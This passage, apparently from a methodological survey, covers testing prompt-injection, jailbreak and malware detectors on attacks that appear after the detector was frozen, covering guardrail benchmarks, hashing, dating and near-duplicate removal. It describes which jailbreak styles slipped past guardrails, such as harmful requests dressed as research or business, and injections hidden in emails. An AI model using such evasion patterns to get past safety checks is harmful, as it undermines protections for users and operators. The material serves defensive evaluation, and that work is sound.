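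These accuracies are hard to compare because the two sets contain different shares of benign prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A model that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at recognising old and new attacks.

The published totals are detailed enough for a rough correction. The estimates below cover only the attacks, and they are ranges because we don't know how many of the ten new benign prompts each model got right.

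| Model | Reported accuracy, public → new | Estimated share of attacks classified correctly, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is about as large as reported. The 26-point drop reported for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B almost disappears. Granite-Guardian's drop disappears too, but the model detected only about half of the attacks in either set and misjudged a third of the benign prompts. The study recommends choosing a guardrail mainly by its ability to generalise. A small drop is a poor measure of that ability, because a detector that guessed at random would show no drop on new prompts.

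Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's result, but so could the style of the new prompts. Many public prompts ask for something plainly harmful, such as a script for hijacking computers. Just over half of the new ones present the request as academic research or company business. Taken together, the models got 97% of the business prompts wrong. The author chose these styles expecting them to get past the models, so these prompts were probably harder from the start.

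Some of the new prompts are also not clearly attacks. In one, a customer who missed a return deadline after a grandmother's death asks for help getting a refund. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A guardrail that allows such prompts may just have been built with a different definition of harm. The labellers agreed closely with one another, but the models' developers might not have agreed with them.

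Results on public prompts provide some evidence that style matters. On average, the models missed 45–46% of the attacks in two public collections of older jailbreaks, but only 8–24% in the categories of JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. Developers could have trained on any of these prompts, so if exposure alone made prompts easy to catch, the models should have caught the older jailbreaks easily too.

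The study acknowledges that it cannot prove contamination. A better test would compare public prompts with new ones in the same style and of similar difficulty, as GSM1k did for school mathematics. Whatever the cause, the 57-point drop shows that Qwen3Guard's public score is a poor guide to how it handles indirect requests.

### A perfect score followed by zero

The largest reported drop comes from *GuardNet* (2026), in which Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested a detector from the company Protect AI. The detector's F1 fell from 1.000 on a private set of 50 benign requests, injections and jailbreaks, generated with a language model, to 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation, and as a failure to recognise attacks published after the detector's release.

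The claim about dates is uncertain because Neves and colleagues do not show that the detector is older than JailbreakBench, which became public around April 2024. More importantly, the harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, such as one for a false article about a president's heroin addiction. These prompts contain no hidden instructions or attempts to override a model's rules, so there is little reason to expect a detector trained to find prompt injections to flag them.

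Fomin's results support this reading. He tested what appears to be the same detector, and it caught none of the plain harmful requests in his data. By contrast, most of the guardrail models in the previous test, which are designed to recognise harmful requests, did fairly well on JailbreakBench. Fomin also found that the Protect AI detector caught only 8% of injections hidden in outside material such as emails. This failure is more serious because the detector is designed to find injections.

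The perfect score is also weak evidence of memorisation. The detector is unlikely to have trained on the 50 private prompts, but Neves and colleagues point out that a language model may have reproduced well-known attack patterns when writing them. The detector may just be good at recognising familiar kinds of injection.

The F1 of zero also makes the detector look worse than it is. Half of the 200 JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67. Neves and colleagues present zero as the detector's best F1 over a range of thresholds, but that can't be right if the range includes a threshold low enough to flag every prompt. The detector's AUC on these prompts was 0.60, a little better than chance.

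GuardNet, the team's own detector, fell from an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 private prompts to 0.71 on JailbreakBench. Benchmark overfitting probably contributed to this drop. Both scores are the best over a range of thresholds, and at the default threshold GuardNet scored only 0.77 on the private prompts. Its 0.71 on JailbreakBench is only slightly higher than the score for flagging everything.

### Comparing the losses

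The drops below are in different units and come from different starting points, so their sizes don't form a ranking.

| Study | Kind of holdout | Reported drop | What the drop can be attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues, jailbreaks from 2023 | Temporal, cut from existing data | Miss rate rises from 0.2% to 5.5% at 0.1% false alarms | Gradual drift |
| Piet and colleagues, automated attacks | Unseen technique, not later | Detection rate of 9–12%, against 99.8% on human-written jailbreaks | Unfamiliar type of attack |
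| Pellegrini and colleagues | Temporal, by release date of the generator | Largest when Stable Diffusion first appears | Drift, especially changes in technology |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | By date of posting, partly post-freeze | RINE's detection rate falls from 75% to 39% | Drift, including harder images, with some doubt about labels |
| Fomin | One whole dataset at a time | AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912 | Change of source, including style and type of attack |
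| *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* | Newly written prompts | Qwen3Guard's accuracy falls from 91.0% to 33.8% | Style and novelty together; contamination possible but unproven |
| Neves and colleagues, Protect AI's detector | A different public benchmark | F1 falls from 1.000 to 0.000 | Mostly prompts of a kind the detector was not built to flag |

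## Freezing the detector and choosing the test periods

Few of the tests in the previous section compared the attack dates with the date the developers stopped changing the detector, but a post-freeze test depends on that comparison. Before collecting attacks, the tester therefore has to settle what the detector consists of, when it stopped changing, and which dates the attacks must come from.

### What to freeze

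Freezing a detector's weights, the numbers fitted in training, isn't enough, because developers can change what the detector flags without retraining it. For example, they can add a phrase to a blocklist or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions on what a language model should look for.

| Part | What to record | How a later change could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files | Retraining can teach the detector the test attacks |
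| Threshold | The exact number | Lowering it raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate |
| Preprocessing | Code that decodes, crops or splits inputs, with software versions | A new decoding step can expose instructions hidden in encoded text |
| System prompt | The full text, with any example attacks | Developers can add a description of a new attack |
| Blocklists and rules | The full lists | One new entry can catch a whole attack family |
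| Online lookups | Switched off, or a log of every reply | The remote database may already list the attack |
| Base model | Exact version, release date and stated training cutoff | The model may have trained on attacks that the tester thinks are new |

Testers often report the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and may choose the threshold that gives this rate using the benign inputs in the test set. That works for comparing methods, but the result depends on a threshold that nobody had before the test. Operators need to know how the false-alarm rate changes at a fixed threshold, because one that gave 1% false alarms in January may give 3% in June.

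Many antivirus programs send a file's fingerprint to the vendor's server to check whether anyone has reported it. If a tester runs January's version in June with the connection open, the program can receive answers based on reports made after January.

For a base model, the release date of the exact version is safer to use than the stated training cutoff, since a model can't have trained on attacks that appeared after its release. The stated cutoff usually refers to pretraining, and the model's developers may have added newer examples in later rounds of training. If a detector's developers finish work in March but switch to a base model released in May, the freeze date moves to May at the earliest.

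### Proving that nothing changed

Developers can prove a freeze with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The procedure is short:

1. The developers put every part of the detector into one archive, with instructions for running it.
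2. They compute the archive's hash and publish it somewhere that records the date and that they can't edit later.
3. The tester collects attacks that first appear after that date.
4. Before running the detector, the tester computes the hash of the archive again and checks that it matches the published one.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents of the archive, so a company can publish it and keep its detector secret.

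A matching hash proves that the archive existed when the developers published the hash and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the company sells the same detector to customers, or that the company didn't select the version after seeing the attacks. A company could publish hashes of 100 versions, wait for the attacks to appear, and hand over whichever version does best on them. This would inflate the score just as picking the best of 100 detectors on an old test set would. The tester should therefore accept only one hash per detector and publish the list of hashes before collection starts.

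Testers can also bias a result, even without meaning to. Someone with twelve weekly scores can find a reason to leave out the two worst weeks. A written analysis plan, which the tester publishes on or before the freeze date, removes most of this freedom. It should state:

- the first and last day of collection, and the sources of attacks and benign inputs
- the smallest acceptable number of attacks, and what happens if fewer arrive
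- the rules for duplicates and disputed labels
- the main measure, such as the detection rate at the frozen threshold
- how to count inputs on which the detector crashes or gives no answer

If something unforeseen forces a change of plan, the tester can publish a dated amendment and report the result both ways.

### Detectors on a vendor's servers

Some detectors are available only as an online service, where the tester sends a prompt and receives a verdict. The vendor can replace the model without telling anyone, and outside testers can't detect the change by hashing the model files because they don't have them.

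The tester can first ask the vendor for a fixed version and a written promise not to change it, and then check the promise by sending the same few hundred control inputs every day. These should not come from the test set, and some should have scores close to the threshold, where small changes are easiest to notice. The first few days show how much the scores vary from run to run, and a larger shift later means the detector has changed. Steady scores are weaker evidence that it has stayed the same, because a new blocklist entry for one attack family would not affect unrelated control inputs.

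If the scores shift, the tester should not average results from before and after the shift. Earlier results still apply to the old version. For the new version, only attacks first seen after the shift count as post-freeze, since the vendor could have used any older attack to update the detector.

If the vendor does not promise to freeze the detector, the tester can still send each attack once, as soon as possible after finding it, and log the time. This gives the vendor hours instead of months to learn about the attack from someone else.

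### The weeks before and after a deadline

Testers of antivirus software have used frozen products for many years. Virus Bulletin, a British magazine that also certifies security products, used to close its test sets a few days before companies had to submit their products, so the companies had time to make sure they detected everything in the sets. *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) introduced an additional test, "Reactive and Proactive", with four sets of malware. Three contain samples first seen in the three weeks before the submission deadline, one set per week (weeks −3, −2 and −1), and the fourth contains samples from the week after it (week +1).

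Companies could have seen the samples in the first three sets, because most came from collections that antivirus laboratories share daily. A company had up to three weeks to process the oldest samples and only days for the newest, so comparing week −3 with week −1 shows how quickly it deals with new malware.

Comparing week −1 with week +1 shows how much a product depends on having seen the malware. Before the deadline, the company could add signatures, patterns that match known malicious files. Products had to detect most of the samples from week +1 by more general methods. Attackers' methods are unlikely to have changed much between the two weeks, so drift should explain little of the difference. A test on attacks from a year later can't separate the effect of drift from the effect of not having seen the malware.

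Hawes expected detection to fall slightly from week −3 to week −1 and then more sharply in week +1. Trials broadly followed this pattern, but many products did surprisingly badly on week −3 compared with week −1. He thought such oddities could have many causes, from the choice of samples to national holidays, and warned readers not to put much faith in a single set of results.

The most useful comparison in this test is how well products detect the new malware in the last week, but the overall score hides it by averaging all four weeks. If one product detects 95% of the malware in each of the first three weeks and 55% in the last, and another detects 85% every week, both average 85%, but the second misses only a third as much of the new malware.

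AV-Comparatives, another testing organisation, used a longer period in 2008. It froze 16 products on 4 August and tested them on samples it received from 4 to 31 August. Starting collection a day later would have been safer, because a sample from the 4th could have made it into that day's update. David Harley of the antivirus company ESET noted on the company's blog, WeLiveSecurity, that the products scanned files without running them, which may be unfair to products that watch how a program behaves.

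Harley also praised AV-Comparatives for taking false alarms into account. He wrote that some products come close to treating every compressed program as suspicious. Such a product can catch a lot of new malware without recognising any of it, but it will also block legitimate software. ESET had an interest in this argument, because its product had few false alarms and received the only "Advanced+" rating. The argument is still right, so a post-freeze test needs new benign inputs as well as new attacks.

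### Working backwards from a known attack

SE Labs' *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018) starts with a well-known attack and works back through old versions of a product. The tester runs the latest version against the attack on a computer with no internet connection. If that version stops the attack, the tester tries successively older ones until one fails or none are left. The date of the oldest successful version is the "earliest predicted date".

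Suppose an attack first appeared in May 2017, and the oldest version that stops it dates from January 2016. The product could have protected its users 16 months before anyone had seen the attack. The test computer has to stay offline because an old version with a connection could download newer updates or query the vendor's current database.

This method avoids the wait for new attacks, and the vendor can't improve a version it has already shipped. But the method needs an archive of old versions, which outsiders rarely have for a hosted detector. The search also stops at the first failure, so it can miss an older version that would have succeeded.

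The SE Labs test is also small. SE Labs uses nine real attacks and makes four variants of each, which gives 45 attacks but perhaps little more than nine independent trials. The test includes 45 legitimate files, and a product that wrongly blocks 6% of legitimate files would have about a 6% chance of blocking none of these 45.

### Testing each version on the next week's attacks

SE Labs warns that its method does not suit products that depend on online services. A similar objection applies to any frozen test. Customers use a product that updates itself and queries the vendor's servers, so a score for a disconnected copy from last year describes a version that few of them run. Freezing also disadvantages companies that have invested in fast updates.

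The solution is to freeze the product more often. The tester saves the version available on Sunday night, tests it on attacks first seen from Monday to the following Sunday, then saves the new version and repeats. Every score comes from attacks newer than the version under test, and no version is more than a week old. Piet and colleagues retrain their jailbreak detector on the same weekly schedule.

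Online lookups can stay on in this kind of test if the tester runs each attack promptly and records the time. During a two-day delay, the vendor could hear about the attack from other customers.

One week may not supply many attacks. With 50 attacks and a true detection rate of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so most week-to-week variation will be noise. Pooling 26 such weeks would give the tester 1,300 attacks and a standard error of 0.8 points, provided the attacks are independent. The combined score reflects how well the company keeps its product up to date, and the detection rate of any single version may differ from it.

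Testing an older version on the same attacks is still useful, because the difference between its score and the current version's shows how much of the protection comes from updates. The older version's score also matters to customers who rarely update, such as those whose computers have no internet connection.

### TESSERACT's rules for dates and proportions

Researchers studying several years of drift usually have to use existing data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets out three rules for doing this with Android malware. Following them produces a temporal holdout, but not necessarily a post-freeze set.

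Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data. Random splits break this rule, so they don't show how well a detector performs on malware families that appeared after its training.

**Benign and malicious test apps have the same dates.** If the malware in a test is older than the benign apps, a detector can do well by estimating an app's age. New versions of Android introduce functions that older apps can't use, so an app that calls one must be recent, and in this test the recent apps are benign.

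**The test has a realistic share of malware.** Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%. Developers can use any share in training, but too much malware in the test inflates precision and F1.

The share of prompts that are attacks varies between operators, so a tester can report the detection and false-alarm rates and let each operator calculate precision for its own traffic.

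### Area under time

Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test period into equal slots, usually months, and calculate a score such as F1 for each. They then summarise the monthly scores as the area under time, or AUT. For a score f and N slots, the formula is:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(xₖ) is the score in slot k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, and the average of those three gives an AUT of 0.68. The ordinary average of the four scores is slightly higher, at 0.70, because the AUT gives the first and last months half as much weight as the others.

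This weighting matters when there are few slots. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest that supplies training apps from 2017 to 2019 and ranks malware detectors by their AUT over four test sets from 2020 to 2022. The latest set, which best shows how a detector has aged, counts for only a sixth of the AUT.

The AUT also does not show the direction of change. The detector in the example would have the same AUT if its scores had come in the opposite order, rising from 0.60 to 0.90. To tell whether a detector is getting worse, a reader also needs the monthly scores.

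Pendlebury and colleagues recommend the shortest slot that contains enough data, which as a rule of thumb means at least 1,000 apps. At 10% malware, a slot of 1,000 has only about 100 malicious apps, so a detection rate near 50% would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Small changes from one month to the next are therefore weak evidence of a real change in detection.

### What the rules did to published detectors

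Pendlebury and colleagues applied their rules to 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a large research archive. They trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Two of the detectors were DREBIN, which uses features such as an app's permissions and web addresses, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. The table gives their F1 scores under different test designs.

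| Share of malware in training and test | Dates | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Random split | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | Training before testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10% | Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Benign apps and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Training after testing | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 10% | All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90% of the test apps are malware, a detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are therefore no evidence of skill, although they make splitting the data by date order seem almost harmless. MaMaDroid's originally reported F1 of up to 0.99 came from data with 86% malware.

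Most of the remaining loss under all three rules came from missed malware. Measured as an AUT over the two years, the detection rate was 48% for DREBIN and 20% for MaMaDroid, while the precision of both stayed above 0.7. A third detector, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features and was later called DeepDrebin, had the highest AUT for F1, at 0.64. MaMaDroid had the best published scores of the three but came last in this test. It also trailed the other two on a random split of the same data, so its high published scores were due more to the proportion of malware in the original test than to the dates.

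Developers can recover some of the loss before the freeze. Pendlebury and colleagues used the first eight months of 2014 for training and the last four to choose the share of malware in the training data, without looking at the test period. For MaMaDroid, they chose 50% instead of 10%. This raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53, but it also raised the number of false alarms over the two test years from 274 to 4,160, or from roughly 0.4% to 6% of the benign apps. The change is a large improvement as measured by F1, but an app store might not consider it one because of the added false alarms.

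Updating the detector helped more. Retraining every month on all the apps seen so far raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68. This required labels for 71,988 apps, about 3,000 a month. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand, so each month's apps would take more than five weeks to label. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions required 709 labels over the whole two years and raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.71.

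These gains may be somewhat overstated. Antivirus programs often change their verdict on an app in the first year, and the researchers chose data old enough for the labels to have settled. A company that retrains at the end of each month has to use the verdicts available at that point.

### Longer test periods

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and four test years, and dropped MaMaDroid. They also let testers calculate the AUT over shorter windows, which solves part of the problem with a single summary number. Their yearly results for F1, with detectors trained only on 2014, show why this matters:

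| Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the first study, the neural network was ahead over the first two years, 0.64 to 0.61, but over all four years the detectors were practically level, at 0.49 and 0.50. Someone who stopped the test after two years would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which design ages better.

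Kan and colleagues found less drift in other kinds of malware. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, with a marked drop at the start of 2018. The dataset's creators had deliberately put more evasive malware into the 2018 part, so the drop doesn't measure natural change. A detector for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but over only ten weeks in 2012, which may be too short for drift to appear.

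### Lucky periods and unlucky datasets

Even a test that follows all three rules can give a misleading result. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares two well-known Android datasets that follow them. Five detectors all scored higher on one dataset than on the other, although the data from both came from the same years, 2014 to 2018.

One reason is what they call temporal luck. A detector may happen to train on an unusually informative year, or face a test year in which malware changes little. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year and tested them on the next, using the harder of the two datasets:

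| Detector | 2014 → 2015 | 2015 → 2016 | 2016 → 2017 | 2017 → 2018 | Average AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

MalScan ranks first with the final pair of years and last with any other pair. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the average AUT over several splits with its standard deviation, which is 0.06 for DREBIN and 0.16 for MalScan. The equivalent in a post-freeze test is to repeat the whole procedure with several freeze dates.

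Kan and colleagues appear to have used the harder dataset, so the two tables together suggest how much newer training data help. On apps from 2018, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.39 when trained on apps from 2014 and 0.80 when trained on apps from 2017. The comparison is rough, since the two teams may have set up the detector differently.

Changes in the source of the apps can also look like drift. When Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from Google Play, its F1 was 0.78 on other apps from Google Play and 0.27 on apps from other markets, without any separation by date. If a tester's sources supply different proportions of the data in different months, the score will move even if attackers do nothing new. The analysis plan should therefore fix the mix of sources for the whole test period, or require separate results for each. (Chow and colleagues also found problems with dating and labelling,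 which belong to the collection of attacks.)

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, used a newer dataset that follows these recommendations. They updated ten detectors every month with labels for 50 to 400 apps and tested them over 30 months, up to December 2024. F1 declined for every detector, however many labels it received. They repeated the test with some of the methods on three older datasets and found a mild decline on one and none on the other two. Whether a tester sees any decline can therefore depend on the choice of dataset.

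The same study shows how a rolling test can use a threshold that changes over time. Each detector passes its least certain cases to a human analyst, and a fixed rule resets the threshold every month using the detector's scores from the previous six months, without labels. Developers who put such a rule in the freeze record have no choices left to make once the attacks start to arrive.

Researchers now have data for much longer tests. *LAMDA* (2025) contains Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. *TIF* (2025) tests detectors trained on 2014 apps against malware from as late as June 2025. The test period ends there because AndroZoo was receiving fewer than 15 new malicious apps a month. At that volume, a single app changes the month's detection rate by about seven percentage points or more.

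## Collecting, dating and labelling later attacks

Once the developers have published the hash of the frozen detector, the tester can start collecting attacks. Antivirus testers have done this for decades, and much of their advice also applies to prompts and images. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and testing laboratories, has issued guidance since 2008. Its *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016, first adopted in 2012) divides the work into collecting samples, checking that they work, and classifying them as malicious, harmless or "gray". For a post-freeze set, the tester also has to date each attack and remove copies of older ones.

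### Sources of new attacks

| Source | What it over-represents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | Attacks on one operator, including many clumsy or repeated attempts | Privacy restrictions, and reading a lot of harmless traffic |
| Forums and repositories | Attacks that people like to share, often in many copies | Cleaning and relabelling |
| Incident reports | Attacks that succeeded and did visible harm | Few cases, often without the full text or file |
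| New research | Novel, often automated techniques that worked in a laboratory | Expertise and computing time to reproduce them |
| Attacks the tester writes | The tester's own ideas | Skilled labour and, for malware, safe handling |

Live traffic is the most realistic source of test prompts, but outsiders can rarely get it. Piet and colleagues thought it would give the most accurate test of jailbreak detectors but ruled it out because of privacy restrictions. An operator with access still has to find the attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, someone has to read about 100,000 prompts to find 100. Reading only the prompts that the current detector flags would be quicker, but the test set would then contain only attacks it already catches. A compromise is to combine several search methods, such as user complaints and checks on the model's answers, with a small random sample to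 estimate how many attacks they miss.

Repositories provide many samples for little effort. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) uses 635,000 samples that volunteers submitted to the website MalwareBazaar between September 2020 and November 2023, or about 16,000 a month. The volunteers choose what to upload, so the collection reflects what they notice.

Prompt collections can be even more lopsided. HiddenLayer, a security company that develops its own prompt-injection detector, reviewed public datasets and found that they often contain too many weak variants of one old jailbreak. In a set of 602,000 contest entries, a large share try to make a model output the same taunting phrase. A detector could do well on those entries by recognising that phrase. HiddenLayer sells private testing and so benefits from doubts about public data, but it also recommends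 several public sets.

Incident reports are better for discovering new attack families than for estimating a detection rate. If the victim was using the detector under test, the attack may have been reported only because the detector missed it.

Research papers can reveal a technique before criminals adopt it, but a release may contain hundreds of versions of one attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a set of jailbreaks that share the same harmful request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. To test whether detectors could catch the technique with other requests, the researchers combined it with 850 different ones. They also ran those requests without the added string, which helps show whether a detector is reacting to the technique or to the request.

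No source of samples is good in every respect. AMTSO rates samples from antivirus vendors as likely to be diverse but highly unlikely to be independent of the products under test. A tester's own crawlers and honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks) are likely to supply fresh and independent samples but unlikely to supply diverse ones. A tester can mix sources in proportions set in advance in the analysis plan and report results for each source separately.

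### Whether testers may write new malware

Writing an attack is the surest way to get one that nobody has seen, but antivirus testers have long disagreed about whether they should. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016, originally from 2009) presents the arguments on both sides without endorsing either.

Supporters point out that many products claim to block threats that nobody has seen before. A program written in the laboratory certainly has no signature yet. Some claims also cover techniques that no criminal has used. To check a company's claim that its product stops every keylogger (a program that records keystrokes), a tester may have to build one that works in a new way.

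Opponents of creating malware for tests reply that real malware is plentiful, with over 45,000 new samples a day in 2009. They argue that laboratory samples may not resemble it, that vendors may waste effort detecting files no customer will ever encounter, and that a sample could escape or serve as a guide for criminals. They prefer to freeze a product and test it on later malware from the field. Supporters object that freezing doesn't work for products that rely on the vendor's servers, although saving and testing a new version every week partly solves this problem.

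The two sides also disagree about whether running existing malware through a tool that compresses or disguises it counts as creating malware. Some say it doesn't, because the program behaves as before. Others say it does, because a virus that copies itself would then spread in a new form. Both sides agree that writing a new malicious program counts, even with known techniques. For a detection rate, ten disguised versions of each of 1,000 samples still count as about 1,000 samples.

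Disguised copies can be useful for other purposes, such as checking antivirus verdicts. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues needed malware that they could identify without relying on those verdicts. They disguised four known ransomware programs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, to make 120 new files. They then ran each file to confirm that it was still malicious.

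The safety objection is weaker for most jailbreak prompts because they don't spread by themselves. The realism objection still applies in full, as the 145 newly written prompts in the earlier guardrail study illustrate. Attacks written by the tester are therefore most useful as a separate group for checking a specific claim. The tester should finish writing them before running the detector on any of them, because if they rewrite each attack until the detector misses it, the results will reflect their persistence.

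### Which date counts

Suppose someone writes a jailbreak in January and shares it in a private chat group in February. The developers freeze their detector on 1 March. The jailbreak appears on a public forum in April, and the tester collects it in June. Judged by the forum post, the jailbreak is newer than the detector, but a developer could have seen it in the chat group before the freeze.

The date an attack was created would show whether it counts as later, but testers rarely know it, and a malware author can set a file's build date to anything. The date an attack was first seen varies by observer, since a vendor may have seen it in customers' traffic long before it reached a public repository.

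Developers may know about an attack months before its publication date, especially when it comes from research, because researchers often warn the affected companies first. The tester knows only the collection date for certain, and that date shows just that the attack existed by then. Submission dates on MalwareBazaar have the same limitation, because a file uploaded in June may have circulated since January.

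The safest rule is to date each attack by the earliest evidence that it existed. The tester can look up a file's hash in older repositories, and search forums and web archives for distinctive phrases from a prompt. These searches can miss earlier appearances, so some attacks will still look newer than they are. Leaving a gap of a few weeks after the freeze date helps, since attacks that surface in the first days are the most likely to have circulated before it. After the test, the vendor can also search its logs and training data for the attacks, though it has little incentive to report matches that would lower its score.

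The test set has to exclude old attacks reposted after the freeze date, because the developers could have trained on them. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the new attacks and 99% of the reposts. If reposts make up 30% of the test set, it will score about 79%, nine points higher than it does on new attacks alone.

### Finding near copies

Reposts often differ slightly from the original, so the tester needs several checks against every public corpus from before the freeze date:

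1. Remove exact copies. For text, convert everything to lower case, standardise the spacing and decode any encoded passages first. For files, compare hashes.
2. Look for shared wording, such as runs of eight or 13 consecutive words that also occur in an older corpus.
3. Look for shared meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
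4. Have people read the borderline pairs, without telling them which attacks the detector caught.

For programs and images, fuzzy or perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the file does, can replace the text comparisons.

Checks on wording alone miss paraphrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) excluded any public dataset in which more than 5% of the prompts shared a run of 13 words with the other datasets or had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to one of their prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, shared little wording with the other datasets, but about 15% of its prompts were close paraphrases of prompts in them. A check for shared 13-word runs also misses copied prompts shorter than 13 words.

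*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) adds a check for whole templates. The researchers dropped a prompt if more than half of it consisted of eight-word runs shared with a single training example, and used exact matching for prompts too short for this test. If any prompt from a human-written jailbreak template failed, they dropped the whole template, which removed 18 of 114 templates. The overlap test sometimes matched a short harmful prompt to a harmless one, but they kept the rule because they had fixed it before seeing the data.

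Injections inside long documents are harder to match. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compares test and training examples by their Jaccard similarity, the number of four-word runs that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The highest value for any test example was 0.39, below the cutoff of 0.5 for a near copy. But that pair contained the same "developer mode" attack, once in the abstract of a scientific paper and once in a list of symptoms, and the surrounding text kept the score below the cutoff. Where possible, the tester should compare only the malicious passages.

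Human review is necessary because a high similarity score can mean different things. In *TAP* (2026), a check on the first 60 characters found no overlap between 144 test prompts and the training data, but an embedding model found two pairs with a similarity above 0.90. In each pair, both prompts requested a passage from a novel, but from different books. Whether that counts as a copy depends on what the test should measure. The right cutoff also varies between embedding models, so the tester can have people judge a few hundred pairs from older data and use their answers to choose the similarity range for human review.

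### How much to remove

Removing every variant of an old attack makes a test set harder than real traffic. Attackers reuse what works, so a detector that recognises new variants of a known template is useful. Keeping all the variants makes the test easier, because a detector can then score well without recognising any new kinds of attack.

One solution is to sort the attacks into copies, variants and new attacks. Copies include old templates with only the harmful question changed. Variants are old attacks that someone has substantially reworked since the freeze date, for example to get past a filter. New attacks use a template or technique with no known predecessor. The tester removes the copies and reports separate detection rates for the variants and the new attacks.

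An operator can then weight the rates to match its own traffic. If a detector catches 95% of variants and 60% of new attacks, and variants make up 80% of the attacks left after copies are removed, it will catch 88% of those attacks. If variants and new attacks are equally common, it will catch 77.5%.

The detector's verdicts must not influence this sorting. AMTSO warns against a similar practice, in which testers who want to test one part of a product first remove the samples that another part detects. Results on the remaining samples no longer measure how well the product protects its users.

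### Defining an attack

Labellers need a written definition that matches what the detector is meant to flag. Protect AI's detector scored zero on JailbreakBench largely because the benchmark uses a different definition. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, flagged only 38.3% of a set of queries that try to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. Many of these queries simply request the instructions, whereas DataSentinel is meant to detect text that diverts a model to a different task. The result is useful to an operator who wants protection against both kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that DataSentinel performs poorly at detecting the diversions it targets.

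The definition should include borderline examples, with instructions for labelling them. For instance, labellers need to know whether a harmful request that uses no trick counts as an attack, and whether a failed attempt does. Piet and colleagues let their detector classify unsuccessful jailbreaks either way, since it only has to block successful ones. An operator who wants to identify persistent attackers would count the failures too. Cases that remain unclear belong in a gray group, with their results reported separately.

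### Checking that attacks work

An attack that does nothing is a poor test, because a detector may be right to ignore it. AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2016) recommends running each malware sample and recording what it changes on the computer. Some malware behaves differently when it detects a monitoring tool, so testers may need to use custom tools or examine the disk after switching the computer off. If they can't run every sample this way, they should at least check that each one loads.

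AMTSO has since extended the idea to AI agents, which can use tools and take actions for a user. Under the June 2026 draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a test case is normally valid only if the harm occurs when the security product is switched off. If the model refuses the malicious instruction by itself, the tester records the refusal separately and gives the product no credit for it. The draft also recommends checking the attack before and after the test, because a model update or a dead web address can make it fail. AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September, according to its *Documents*.

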